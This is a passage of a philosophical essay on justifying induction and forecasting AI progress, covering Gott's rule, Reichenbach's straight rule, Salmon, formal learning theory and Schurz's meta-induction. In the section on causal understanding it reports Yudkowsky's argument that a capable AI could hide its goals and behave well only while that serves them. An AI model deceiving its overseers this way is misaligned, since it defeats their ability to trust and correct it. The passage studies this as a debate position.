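Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper came out. The 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. But he chose these leaders without regard to how long they had been in office, and most people in such a group are bound to be somewhere in the middle of their terms. The physicist Carlton Caves objected that we can infer nothing from this about a single case whose age we know.

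In a second paper with the same title, Caves (2008) illustrated the point with the ages of 24 dogs, which he had collected in 1999 from people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six dogs over ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would die sooner, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott declined them, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list.

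Caves argues that once we know how old something is, its prospects depend on how long things of its kind last, and it no longer matters that we came upon it at a random moment. For a dog of known age, for example, we can use what everyone roughly knows about how long dogs live. He showed that Gott's rule is correct for a known age only if lifetimes have a particular distribution, in which half of the things that reach any age go on to reach twice that age. He allowed that the rule is "your best bet" when nobody can identify a time scale, but that is hardly true of AI. Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study data centre construction think the present rate of scaling can continue for another few years.

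Reichenbach's argument can't supply what is missing, because it assumes nothing about when anyone comes upon a series. A user of the straight rule can start anywhere and will still approach the limit if there is one. Counted by year, the AI trend has held in all of the past seven, so the straight rule's user posits that it will hold in practically every year to come. That is a blind posit, meaning that its weight is unknown. Alexander's 22% is an attempt to give it a weight, and for Reichenbach a weight has to come from knowledge of other series.

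The assumption that we observe things at no special time can also be badly wrong, since some things attract most of their observers near the end. Suppose a fraudulent investment scheme takes in twice as many new people each year and collapses at the end of its sixth year. For every person who joined in the first year, 32 join in the sixth, more than in all the earlier years combined. Those 32 see a scheme that has paid out for five years. Gott's rule gives it a 5/6 chance of lasting at least another year, but it collapses less than a year after they join.

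AI could follow this pattern without being a fraud. Far fewer people asked in 2019 how long its progress would last than ask now. If interest keeps growing until the trend breaks, most of the people who ever ask will do so late in its life, and the rule will mislead them. But the trend may equally have decades left, in which case people asking today are early.

A better reason to expect old trends to outlast young ones doesn't depend on when anyone observes them. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) showed that this tendency arises even when a thing's risk of ending is constant, provided we are uncertain what the risk is. Suppose that half of all trends have a 50% chance of breaking each year and the other half have a 10% chance. A new trend has a 53% chance of lasting two years. A trend that has already lasted seven years almost certainly has the 10% risk, and its chance of lasting two more is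 80%. That chance can never rise above 81%, whereas Gott's rule gives a 100-year-old trend a 98% chance of lasting two more years. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the tendency for some categories of things but not for others.

Alexander's default is a fair challenge to someone who claims to know nothing about how AI works but is sure that progress is about to stall. Ignorance alone doesn't justify the 22% figure, which assumes that half of the trends that reach any given age last to twice that age. People could check this assumption by collecting many trends, listing each as a row in a grid like the chemists', and counting how many last that long.

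## The case that the argument gives no guidance for the next few years

A company deciding whether to build a data centre needs a forecast for the next few years. But Reichenbach's proof is about an infinite series, and it gives no date by which someone using the straight rule will be close to the limit.

Critics object that the straight rule can be badly wrong at any finite time, and that the proof supports so many other rules equally well that it permits any forecast.

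### Any error at any time

Briesen attributes the first complaint to Salmon, Brian Skyrms and Laurence BonJour, among others. The frequency so far may be as far from the limit as possible, no matter how many cases someone has observed. Even if the first million cases are all successes, the limit could be 0.

BonJour thought that a justification of induction should give us reason to think that inductive conclusions are likely to be true. A proof about the limit doesn't do this for any conclusion people have reached so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that people need a justification that applies in the short run, because that is when they make their inductions.

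Some defenders of the straight rule praise it as self-correcting. The philosopher Max Black objected that new data merely revise the estimate, and may move it away from the truth. Suppose a coin that lands heads half the time in the long run gives one head, one tail, and then eight heads in a row. The rule's user has the correct estimate, 0.5, after two tosses, but revises it to 0.9 after ten. Salmon replied in 1957 that persistent use of the rule must still eventually bring the estimates close to the limit, if there is one. He was right about the eventual outcome, but the next few revisions can still make the estimate worse, as Black said.

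How much this matters depends on why someone wants a prediction. Hitchcock (2017) writes in *Introductory Essay* that Salmon later distinguished three reasons for predicting: to satisfy curiosity, to test a theory, and to guide a practical decision. A curious person can wait for more data. Hitchcock's example of a practical decision is NASA's Curiosity rover, which left Earth in November 2011 and landed on Mars in August 2012. Its engineers had to know nine months ahead where Mars would be and trust a landing procedure they couldn't test on Earth. Hearing that their estimates would be right eventually would not have helped them.

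John Maynard Keynes remarked that in the long run we are all dead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Clark Glymour's reply that a method which doesn't guarantee success in the long run won't succeed in the short run either, so induction is the best candidate for both. Franz Huber similarly compares long-run success to logical consistency, which is a minimum requirement on our beliefs but doesn't make them true.

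Glymour is right about guarantees. If a method were certain to come close to the limit within ten cases and stay there, it would also converge. But no method has that guarantee, and a method without it can do well early on and still fail to converge. For example, someone who posits one half for every coin, regardless of the tosses, is right about fair coins from the start. She never corrects her error about a biased coin, but that may not matter if she has to bet today and most coins are fair.

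Briesen thinks the complaint reflects the open-endedness of science more than any fault in induction, and so isn't devastating. That answer is fair for a scientist who can keep revising an estimate, but not for a company that has to pay for a building.

### Rules that agree only in the end

The second complaint concerns rival convergent rules, which differ from the straight rule now but approach it as data accumulate. Suppose that 8 of the first 10 trials succeed. The straight rule gives 0.8 as the limiting frequency of success. A rival rule subtracts 5/n from the observed frequency, where n is the number of trials, and posits 0 if the result is negative, so it gives 0.3. If successes keep coming at the same rate, the two rules compare as follows.

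| Trials | Successes | Straight rule | Rule that subtracts 5/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.795 |

After 1,000 trials the rules differ by only 0.005, and the difference keeps shrinking towards zero. So if the observed frequency has a limit, both rules converge to it. Reichenbach's proof applies equally to both and gives no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.3 after ten trials.

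The number 5 is arbitrary. Someone who would rather posit 0.1 can subtract 7/n. Someone who wants to keep positing 0.1 for fifty years can do that and then switch to the observed frequency, and this rule also converges. Any forecast a person would like to make now follows from some convergent rule. Salmon, who thought Reichenbach's approach the most promising, considered it a serious defect that the argument justifies "too wide a variety of rules".

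These examples are contrived, but some rivals are sensible. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before taking the frequency. For 8 successes in 10 trials, it gives 9/12, or 0.75. The electric aircraft doubled its range four times out of four, so the straight rule puts the limiting frequency of doublings at 1, while Laplace's rule puts it at 5/6. After only four cases, many people would find 5/6 more reasonable.

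### Simplicity and risk

Reichenbach knew about the rival rules but thought the choice among them was "not of a great relevance", because they all lead to the same value if people follow them for long enough. He still argued for choosing the straight rule because it is simpler and carries the smallest risk.

Reichenbach meant only that the rule is easier to handle when he called it simpler. He called this descriptive simplicity and accepted that it has no bearing on truth. It is a good reason for choosing between two descriptions of the same thing, such as a distance in kilometres or in miles. But 0.8 and 0.3 are different claims about the world. A company that would build its data centre if the figure were 0.8, but not if it were 0.3, should not choose between the figures by asking which rule is easier to use.

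Huber defends the free choice of a rule by pointing out that there are also different systems of deductive rules, and nobody demands a reason for using one rather than another. But those deductive systems permit the same inferences, whereas the convergent inductive rules give different answers at every stage anyone will reach. Briesen argues that the straight rule is more fundamental because the others work only by gradually approaching it. But the straight rule and Laplace's rule approach each other, so we could equally describe the straight rule as Laplace's rule with a correction that shrinks to zero.

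Reichenbach's claim about risk would be a better reason, but it is false if the risk of a posit is the largest error it could turn out to have. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the limiting frequency could still be anything from 0 to 1, so a posit of 0.8 could be wrong by as much as 0.8, but a posit of 0.3 by at most 0.7. The safest posit by this measure is 0.5, whatever the data.

We could instead compare typical errors, but to calculate them we have to assume something about the series, for example that the trials are independent and have a fixed chance of success. If that chance is 0.8, the typical (root-mean-square) error after ten trials is about 0.126 for the straight rule and 0.117 for Laplace's. If it is 0.95, the errors are 0.069 and 0.094. Laplace's rule does better after ten trials whenever the chance is between about 0.14 and 0.86. So to tell which rule is less risky, we would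 need to know roughly where the limit is, which is what we wanted to use the rule to estimate.

### The practical limit

Reichenbach answered the complaint about the long run with the concept of a practical limit. For a company with a ten-year plan and yearly data, a series has a practical limit only if its frequency settles within about ten cases.

With a deadline, it is no longer true that the straight rule succeeds if any rule does. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the first ten trials happen to include eight successes, and the company has to decide after the tenth. The rule that subtracts 5/n from the observed frequency gives exactly 0.3, while the straight rule is wrong by 0.5. The rival succeeds only by luck, but this is still a counterexample, because Reichenbach's claim was supposed to hold for every series that has a limit. It is still true that someone who projects the observed frequency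 will be nearly right if it has settled near its limit by the deadline, but that does not rank the straight rule above its rivals.

The observed frequency also settles slowly when there is only one case a year. If the aircraft fails to double its range in the year after its four doublings, the frequency falls from 1 to 0.8. The forecaster would need an unbroken record of at least 20 years for a single failure to lower the frequency by less than 0.05. She could get more cases by counting months instead of years, but they would all come from the same short period, so she would learn little from them about anything that changes only once in a decade.

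### Salmon's two conditions

In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon (1963) tried to defend the straight rule by excluding its rivals. He added two conditions that an acceptable rule must meet and argued that the rivals lead to contradictions.

The first is that the estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must add up to 1. The rule that subtracts 5/n fails this. After 8 successes and 2 failures, it estimates the limiting frequency of success as 0.3 and that of failure as 0, since 0.2 − 0.5 is negative. These estimates add up to only 0.3, even though every trial either succeeds or fails.

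Someone could repair the rule by subtracting 5/n from the frequency of successes and adding whatever was taken away to the frequency of failures, so that the estimates add up to one. Salmon's second condition, linguistic invariance, excludes this version because its estimates depend on how people name the outcomes. Suppose a trend has held in 8 years out of 10. A forecaster who calls a year a success when the trend holds will estimate 0.3 for holds and 0.7 for breaks. An investor who is betting against the trend calls a year a success when it breaks. Subtracting 5/n from 0.2 would give him a negative number, so he estimates 0 for breaks and 1 for holds. The two contradict each other even though they applied the same rule to the same record.

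Laplace's rule passes both of these tests, since it treats successes and failures alike, but it fails if we describe the outcomes more finely. With two outcomes, holding and breaking, it gives 9/12, or 0.75, for holding. If we divide the breaks into years when growth slowed and years when it stopped, the rule adds one imaginary case to each of three outcomes. The estimate for holding then falls to 9/13, or about 0.69, only because we described the other years in more detail.

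We can see roughly why the straight rule alone survives by describing ten trials so finely that each has a different outcome. If the estimate for an outcome can depend only on how often it occurred, all ten must get the same estimate, which is 1/10 because the estimates add up to one. If we then call eight of them "success", the other two still get 1/10 each, which leaves 8/10 for success.

These conditions select a rule elegantly, but they don't answer the first complaint. A forecaster who meets them won't contradict herself, but she can still be as wrong as before. With only four years of evidence, they also commit her to the extreme answer that the limiting frequency of doublings for the aircraft is 1. She can't lower that estimate the way Laplace would.

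A rule that doesn't depend on the choice of words is also harder to find than these cases suggest, and the straight rule itself can produce contradictory predictions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue. If we apply the straight rule to both words, we predict that emeralds first observed later will be both green and blue.

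The same construction works for the aircraft. A year counts as "regular" if it is one of the first five and the range doubles, or if it comes later and the range stays the same. All four doublings on record happened in regular years. The straight rule therefore gives a limiting frequency of 1 for both doublings and regular years, but after the fifth year, a year in which the range doubles cannot be regular.

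Salmon accepted that the straight rule is consistent only if we restrict the words to which we apply it, and according to Hitchcock, he thought his vindication needed an answer to Goodman. Goodman's own answer was to prefer entrenched words, those that people have often used in earlier projections, such as "green" rather than "grue." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that under this policy science could never confirm anything new. This is a particular problem for forecasters of a new technology, who often have to track it with recently invented measures.

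Salmon continued to believe in the programme and argued in 1991 that it can succeed with certain additions. Others disagree, including Sterkenburg, who judges in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that Reichenbach's own version, based on the straight rule, was "ultimately not convincing".

### Fewest changes of mind

Another way to choose among convergent methods is to require more than convergence. Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, credits Reichenbach's theory with inspiring formal learning theory, which combines his standards of inductive success with techniques from logic and the theory of computation. Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and others have studied which methods reach the truth with the fewest retractions, or changes of mind.

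Suppose the question is whether the aircraft's range will double every year forever or fail to double in some year. One forecaster says it will always double and gives this up only if a year passes without a doubling, so she changes her mind at most once.

A second forecaster says from the start that the range will eventually fail to double. If it does double forever, he has to abandon this opinion at some point, or his method will never reach the truth. But if he abandons it after ten doublings, the range may fail to double the next year, and he will have to change his mind again. However long he waits, he risks two changes of mind, while the first forecaster risks only one.

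A third forecaster offers no opinion for ten years and then says that the range will always double. She also risks only one change of mind, if forming a first opinion doesn't count as one. Learning theorists exclude her by also requiring methods to reach the truth as quickly as possible. If the doubling never stopped, she would reach the truth ten years later than necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte proved that only the usual inductive method, which prefers simpler hypotheses, meets both requirements.

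This improves on convergence alone because it gives definite advice when the series is short. After four doublings, the forecaster should say the range will always double, and she must not predict a break just because she feels one is due.

But nothing guarantees that the advice is close to the truth at a given time. The theory counts how often people change their minds but not how much they lose each time. If the doubling fails in year six, the first forecaster has changed her mind only once, but she may have spent year five building a factory. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber treats the preference for simplicity as a means of reaching the truth efficiently, but this gives a reason for the preference only to people with that aim. An investor may care more about avoiding one ruinous mistake than about changing her mind as rarely as possible.

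The advice also depends on which possibilities people take seriously. The polynomial that fits the aircraft's first five measurements predicts 310 kilometres for year six, whereas doubling predicts 320. If these are the only two possibilities, a forecaster can start with either and change her mind at most once, when the sixth measurement comes in, so counting retractions doesn't favour doubling. With a new technology, people often don't know which possibilities to include.

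The argument also does not help with the choice between 0.8 and 0.3. A series can consist of successes until a forecaster's estimate rises above 0.9, then of failures until the estimate falls below 0.1, and can repeat this any number of times before it settles. A forecaster with a convergent rule has to follow these swings, because for all she knows the latest run will go on forever. So neither the straight rule nor any of its rivals has a maximum number of large revisions.

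### When the decision comes first

The choice among these rules matters less for bread than for a new technology. After 5,000 nourishing loaves, the rule that subtracts 5/n differs from the straight rule by only 0.001. A sceptic could subtract 5,000/n instead, so even a long record doesn't bring every rival rule close to the straight rule. But the rules that anyone is seriously tempted to use give nearly the same answer, so people who eat bread don't need to choose among them.

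Reichenbach's proof equally supports rules that give different estimates for AI. The AI trend has held in all seven years since 2019. From that record, the straight rule estimates the limiting frequency of years in which the trend holds as 1, Laplace's rule as 0.89, and the rule that subtracts 5/n as 0.29. Forecasts of growth rates have the same problem, because they also have to start from a few early figures.

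Sterkenburg explains that some methods of combining several forecasters' predictions do have guarantees for every finite series. These guarantees only limit how much worse the combination can do than the individual forecasters in it, and they don't show that any of the forecasters is good.

Reichenbach's advice to posit, observe and revise suits small, frequent decisions. A baker who overestimates today's demand can bake fewer loaves tomorrow. But a company that builds a data centre commits most of the money before it learns whether its forecast was right, and a government may have to write a law before the technology has much of a track record. If the AI trend holds every year, the rule that subtracts 5/n will not come within 0.1 of the straight rule until 2069, and the data centre will probably be obsolete long before then.

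## The case for causal understanding over extrapolation

The straight rule and its rivals all start from the record of past cases. Some writers on AI think that forecasters in a new domain should instead reason from whatever produces that record. They make three claims: that the trend will break, that it will continue but doesn't measure what people care about, and that a better method than extrapolation exists. Only the last conflicts with Reichenbach, who never promised that a trend would continue or that people would measure the right thing.

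### An unbroken record of payments

In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a March 2024 dialogue, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, a return of 20% a year. The company's spokesperson tells the public to expect the same in future. He calls this the empirical prediction, arguing that anyone who expects otherwise has to speculate about the hidden motives of the owner, Bernie Bankman.

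A character called the Epistemologist replies that the spokesperson is speculating too. The past payments and the next one are different events, so predicting the next one from the past ones requires a theory that connects them. Bankman may be investing the money well, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. Nobody has observed him doing either, and both are consistent with the past payments.

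Hume made much the same point, but he applied it to all knowledge at once. Yudkowsky assumes that we know a good deal about the world and can use that knowledge to choose between the theories. For example, we know that earning 20% every year is extremely hard, and that people run frauds of this kind.

With the fraud theory, we can also work out a date by which the company must fail, which we can't do from the record of payments alone. Suppose the company earns nothing, every investor pays in $100 and withdraws $144 two years later, and nobody invests twice. Each group of investors then has to be 44% larger than the one before. If the first group has 1,000 people and the city has 100,000 adults, the first ten groups use up about 85,000 of them. The eleventh group would need 38,000 people, but only 15,000 are left. So the company can pay nine groups in full but must fail by year 20. In a city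 of a million adults, it must fail by year 32.

Someone who applies the straight rule to the payments after year 18 has seen nine full payments out of nine and estimates the limiting frequency as 1. But the perfect record is evidence of fraud. Suppose, generously, that an honest fund could pay this much in two periods out of three, while a fraud pays every time until it collapses. Nine payments in a row are then up to (3/2)⁹, or about 38, times as likely from a fraud as from an honest fund.

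None of this refutes Reichenbach. Yudkowsky concedes that someone with "no other data and no other model of the world" should expect 144% again. Reichenbach sets a similar condition for using the straight rule alone, and both men would agree that Bankman's investors don't meet it.

A coming break does make Reichenbach's conclusion less useful, because a person who relies on the payments alone learns of the break only when she loses her money. But knowing that a break is coming helps her only a little if nobody can say when. The Epistemologist can't say whether the company will fail within two years. In an extreme case, the blog Cold Takes argues that the world economy can't keep growing at its recent rate for another 10,000 years because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms. (At 2% a year, the economy would end up about 10⁸⁶ times its present size.) This is about as safe as a prediction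 of a trend break can be, but it doesn't help a company plan a data centre.

A trend can also break upwards. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They inferred this possible break from its cause, and nobody could have inferred it by extrapolating a steady trend.

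Yudkowsky was criticising a different inference about AI, from the good behaviour of present systems to the good behaviour of much more capable ones. He argues that a system clever enough to hide its goals would behave well as long as doing so served those goals, as Bankman does. The analogy is weaker for trends in what AI can do. Bankman pays early investors to attract later ones, but it's hard to see who could fake years of growth in computing power for a similar purpose.

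### What the curve measures

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line on a graph that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows what a given height on the line means.

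Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers can project this number quite well, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares they can't say which perplexity will bring a given level of skill at chess, let alone the ability to kill everyone, and have to "run the AI and find out".

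Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) provide good evidence for this gap in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reexamined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that scores rose predictably as models got better at predicting text on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell, rose and fell again, showed no trend, or were too noisy to project. The details of the experiment also mattered, since scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but went up and down in another.

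"Nobody knows" is therefore too strong for some tasks, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. So each level of perplexity seems to correspond to particular abilities, but developers mostly find out which ones by building the models.

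In other fields, too, a forecaster can extrapolate a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. *Generalizing from One Trend* gives the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that world population growth would cause hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. The population grew past the level at which he expected disaster, but food production also grew, and the average person ate more.

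Counting the wrong thing doesn't affect Reichenbach's proof, which applies to whatever people choose to count. But for someone who has to act, it may be worse than a trend break. A forecaster can see from new data that a trend has broken, but if she has projected the wrong quantity, the new data will keep matching her projection, and she won't discover the mistake by positing and correcting.

She could project the ability itself instead of perplexity. That is sensible if AI systems already have the ability to some degree, but if they lack it entirely, her record contains only failures.

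### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Ege Erdil makes the same distinction in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), an essay published by the research group Epoch AI. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, he recommends reasoning from first principles about how hard they are. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate that value.

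His best evidence is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table doesn't include answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics. Someone who extrapolated from it would have missed nearly everything that people found impressive about AI in 2025.

Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, 23% of those are worth automating, and automation cuts their cost by 15%. That makes 4.6% of tasks about 17.6% more productive, a gain of roughly 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for improved versions of 2024's language models. But the 20% covers only tasks those models could be used for, and he expects the AI of 2034 to do many others. If AI affected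 60% of tasks, the same calculation would give 2.4%.

The straight rule does very badly here. If AI has failed at a task every time, the observed frequency of success is 0, and someone using the rule posits that it will always be 0. Carbon had a similar record in Reichenbach's grid, and chemists did better than the rule by looking at other substances.

Erdil reasons that a machine with the same resources as a human brain should be able to do whatever the brain can. He puts the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over the billion seconds (roughly 30 years) in which a person grows up and learns. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

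Erdil then estimates when developers will find one. Suppose they have used 10³⁰ operations so far, and the total they need is equally likely to lie in any of the 15 factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true chance should be well above that, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

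If this sort of reasoning works, it directly challenges the claim that no method does better than induction. Reichenbach's usual answer is that a user of induction can learn to trust any method that keeps succeeding. This is correct, but the learning is slow. He could also say that much of what people call causal understanding consists of the linked inductions he preferred to the straight rule alone. That reply would save his general position, but he would have to give up forecasting from trends alone.

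### Where the numbers come from

Causal models need numbers, which people mostly get from experience. Erdil's thousandfold growth in computation is itself a trend forecast. If the growth were only a hundredfold, his 20% would fall to 13%. The date by which Bankman's company must fail likewise depends on how many people live in the city and how many of them withdraw their money.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to predict without induction. But it doesn't show that causal models are as unreliable as trend forecasts, because some inductions are much safer than others. The number of adults in a city is easier to project than a fraud's payments, and a tenfold error in that number shifts the latest possible date of the fraud's failure by only 12 years.

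The weakest part of Erdil's estimate is the assumption that the 15 factors of ten are equally likely. It has little basis in experience, because nobody has a record of searches for brain-like algorithms. If the search could take at most 10³⁶ operations, the same method would give 50% instead of 20%. In Reichenbach's terms, the 20% is a blind posit, although it looks like an appraised one.

### Several models of one past

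People who reason about causes can also know the same history and reach very different conclusions. In the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to push US economic growth above 5% a year, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expects it to take 10 to 15.

Erdil has also changed his own forecast. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence was another three decades away. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That is a large change for 19 months, though the two milestones may not be quite the same.

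In the November debate, Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil attributed the difference mainly to their disagreement over whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed stock of computers.

Trend forecasters face the same difficulty, as the three forecasts for the electric aircraft showed. Two people who extrapolate different curves can often only wait to see which is right, whereas Erdil and Kokotajlo know what they disagree about and can look for evidence on it now. For instance, they can check how much faster research goes when AI systems do more of it. But the decisive evidence about an intelligence explosion might not arrive until one has started.

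### Testing the model

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory without the evidence needed to justify relying on it. They think a theory about future superintelligent AI should also make testable predictions about present systems. Their example is a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be planning to poison everyone. Both theories fit the fact that he brought cookies, but nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

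The coworker's case has the same structure as Bankman's, but the right answer is the opposite, because most people who share cookies are harmless and most people who promise a steady 20% a year are not. So we can't work out which hidden cause to believe just by noticing that several fit the record. To decide whether AI is more like the coworker or more like Bankman, we need evidence from outside the record.

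One partial test of Erdil's comparison with the brain is his prediction in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He argued that evolution had far longer to perfect perception and movement than abstract reasoning. The predicted order has held up well so far. He still advised forecasters to combine such comparisons with recent trends.

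The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* replies that nobody has tested the general rule behind this, that what is easy for people is hard for AI and vice versa. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, so the tasks that remain are bound to fit the rule. The essay also notes that people cited computer vision as a hard problem of this kind until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. These objections are strong against the rule but weaker against Erdil's list, because he wrote it before the results came in.

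Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the demand for tests, which is that people can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill them, but the ideas have to work once it is strong enough. If they are right, a theory that passes every early test may still fail when it matters. The warning is fair, but it applies to their own theory as much as to anyone's trend line.

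They could reply that some outcomes are predictable even when the details aren't. Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will go, but everyone knows the ice will melt. We are sure because people have often watched ice melt, and because the theory of heat has passed many tests on other things. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligent AI, and no theory of how one would behave has passed comparable tests.

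## The case for choosing forecasting methods by their track record

Someone choosing between a trend forecaster, a causal modeller and a panel of experts could ask which has been right most often. Reichenbach used this kind of comparison to answer the objection that a soothsayer could predict events even in a world without limiting frequencies. Briesen considers this the most serious objection to Reichenbach's argument.

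Suppose a soothsayer correctly predicts every toss of a coin. Someone using the straight rule will learn that the coin lands heads half the time, but will still predict only about half of the individual tosses correctly.

Reichenbach replied that someone using the rule could learn to consult the soothsayer by looking at his record, but didn't develop the idea. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that the record gives her a reason to think the soothsayer reliable but doesn't show that her own predictions will be as good as his. She will have made many bad predictions before his record convinces her, and he may lose his ability the day she starts following him. She needs a rule for turning records into predictions, and a proof that the rule predicts about as well as the best adviser.

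The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed such a rule, with a proof that draws on results from machine learning. His approach, which he calls meta-induction, is to predict events by weighting the forecasts of all available methods according to their past success.

### The prediction game

Schurz describes forecasting as a game played in rounds. In each round, every method in a finite pool predicts the next event in a series. Each event is coded as a number from 0 to 1, and predictions use the same scale. If the prediction is p and the outcome is e, the method scores 1 − |p − e|. Its success rate is its average score so far. The pool can include a trend line, a causal model and a soothsayer, as long as the meta-inductivist can see their predictions and keep their scores.

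The pool contains only methods she can consult, because no method can match every conceivable rival. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable rule that assigns probabilities to yes-or-no events, we can construct a series in which each event is the outcome to which the rule gave the lower probability. The rule does badly throughout, but the series is computable, so some other rule predicts it perfectly.

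Briesen shows that copying whichever method was right in the last round can fail every time. Suppose two methods always make opposite predictions and take turns being right. Each is right half the time, but a person who copies the last winner is wrong in every round after the first. Copying the method with the best overall record can also fail if methods get worse once people copy them, as a rule for picking shares might.

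No policy is safe if the forecaster has to answer yes or no. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg considers a pool in which one method always predicts yes and the other always predicts no. The meta-inductivist could be wrong in every round, whichever method she follows, although one of the two must be right at least half the time. If she is allowed to hedge, she can predict 0.5 and never lose more than half a point in any round.

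She can hedge by using Schurz's rule. The attractivity of a method is its success rate minus her own. She ignores every method whose attractivity is zero or negative, weights the others in proportion to their attractivity, and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. In the first round, she weights all the methods equally.

Suppose one method always predicts 1, the other always predicts 0, and the events alternate between the two. Her average error over the first ten rounds is 0.66, compared with 0.5 for each method and nearly 1 for the person who copies the last winner. Her average then falls towards 0.5.

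### Three forecasts for the aircraft

We can use the rule to predict the yearly growth in the electric aircraft's range, coded from 0 for no growth to 1 for a doubling, if we assume that the range never shrinks and never more than doubles in a year. The range in kilometres has no known maximum, so we can't code it from 0 to 1.

The forecaster starts scoring the methods in her pool after the fifth measurement, 160 kilometres. One method extends the exponential trend and predicts 100% growth every year. Another assumes a plateau is coming and predicts half of the previous year's growth. The third predicts no change. Suppose the range doubles in each of the next two years, then grows by 50%, 20% and 0% in the three years after that.

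| Year | Actual growth | Exponential | Plateau | No change | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 20% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 46% |
| Total error (points) | | 230 | 115 | 270 | 226 |

In year 6 she predicts the plain average, 50%. After that year only the exponential method has a better record than hers, so she follows it alone for three years, including year 9, when growth is only 20%. By then her errors total 180 points, against 130 for the exponential method and 105 for the plateau method. Their totals are 50 and 75 points lower than hers, so she gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Her forecast for year 10 is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10, or 46%.

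Her total error is nearly twice that of the plateau method. Starting from the same average and then copying the overall leader would have lowered it to 190. The advantage of weighting is that no series of events can keep her far behind the best method in the pool for long.

### The theorem and its bound

The optimality theorem holds for every series of events and every finite pool. If the pool has m methods, then after n rounds the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least

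(success rate of the best method) − √(m/n).

As n grows, √(m/n) shrinks to zero, so in the long run the meta-inductivist does at least as well as any method in the pool. The theorem doesn't require the events to have limiting frequencies or the methods' success rates to settle, and it holds even if a soothsayer is trying to deceive her. It therefore supports a repaired version of Reichenbach's claim, that meta-induction will succeed if any available method does.

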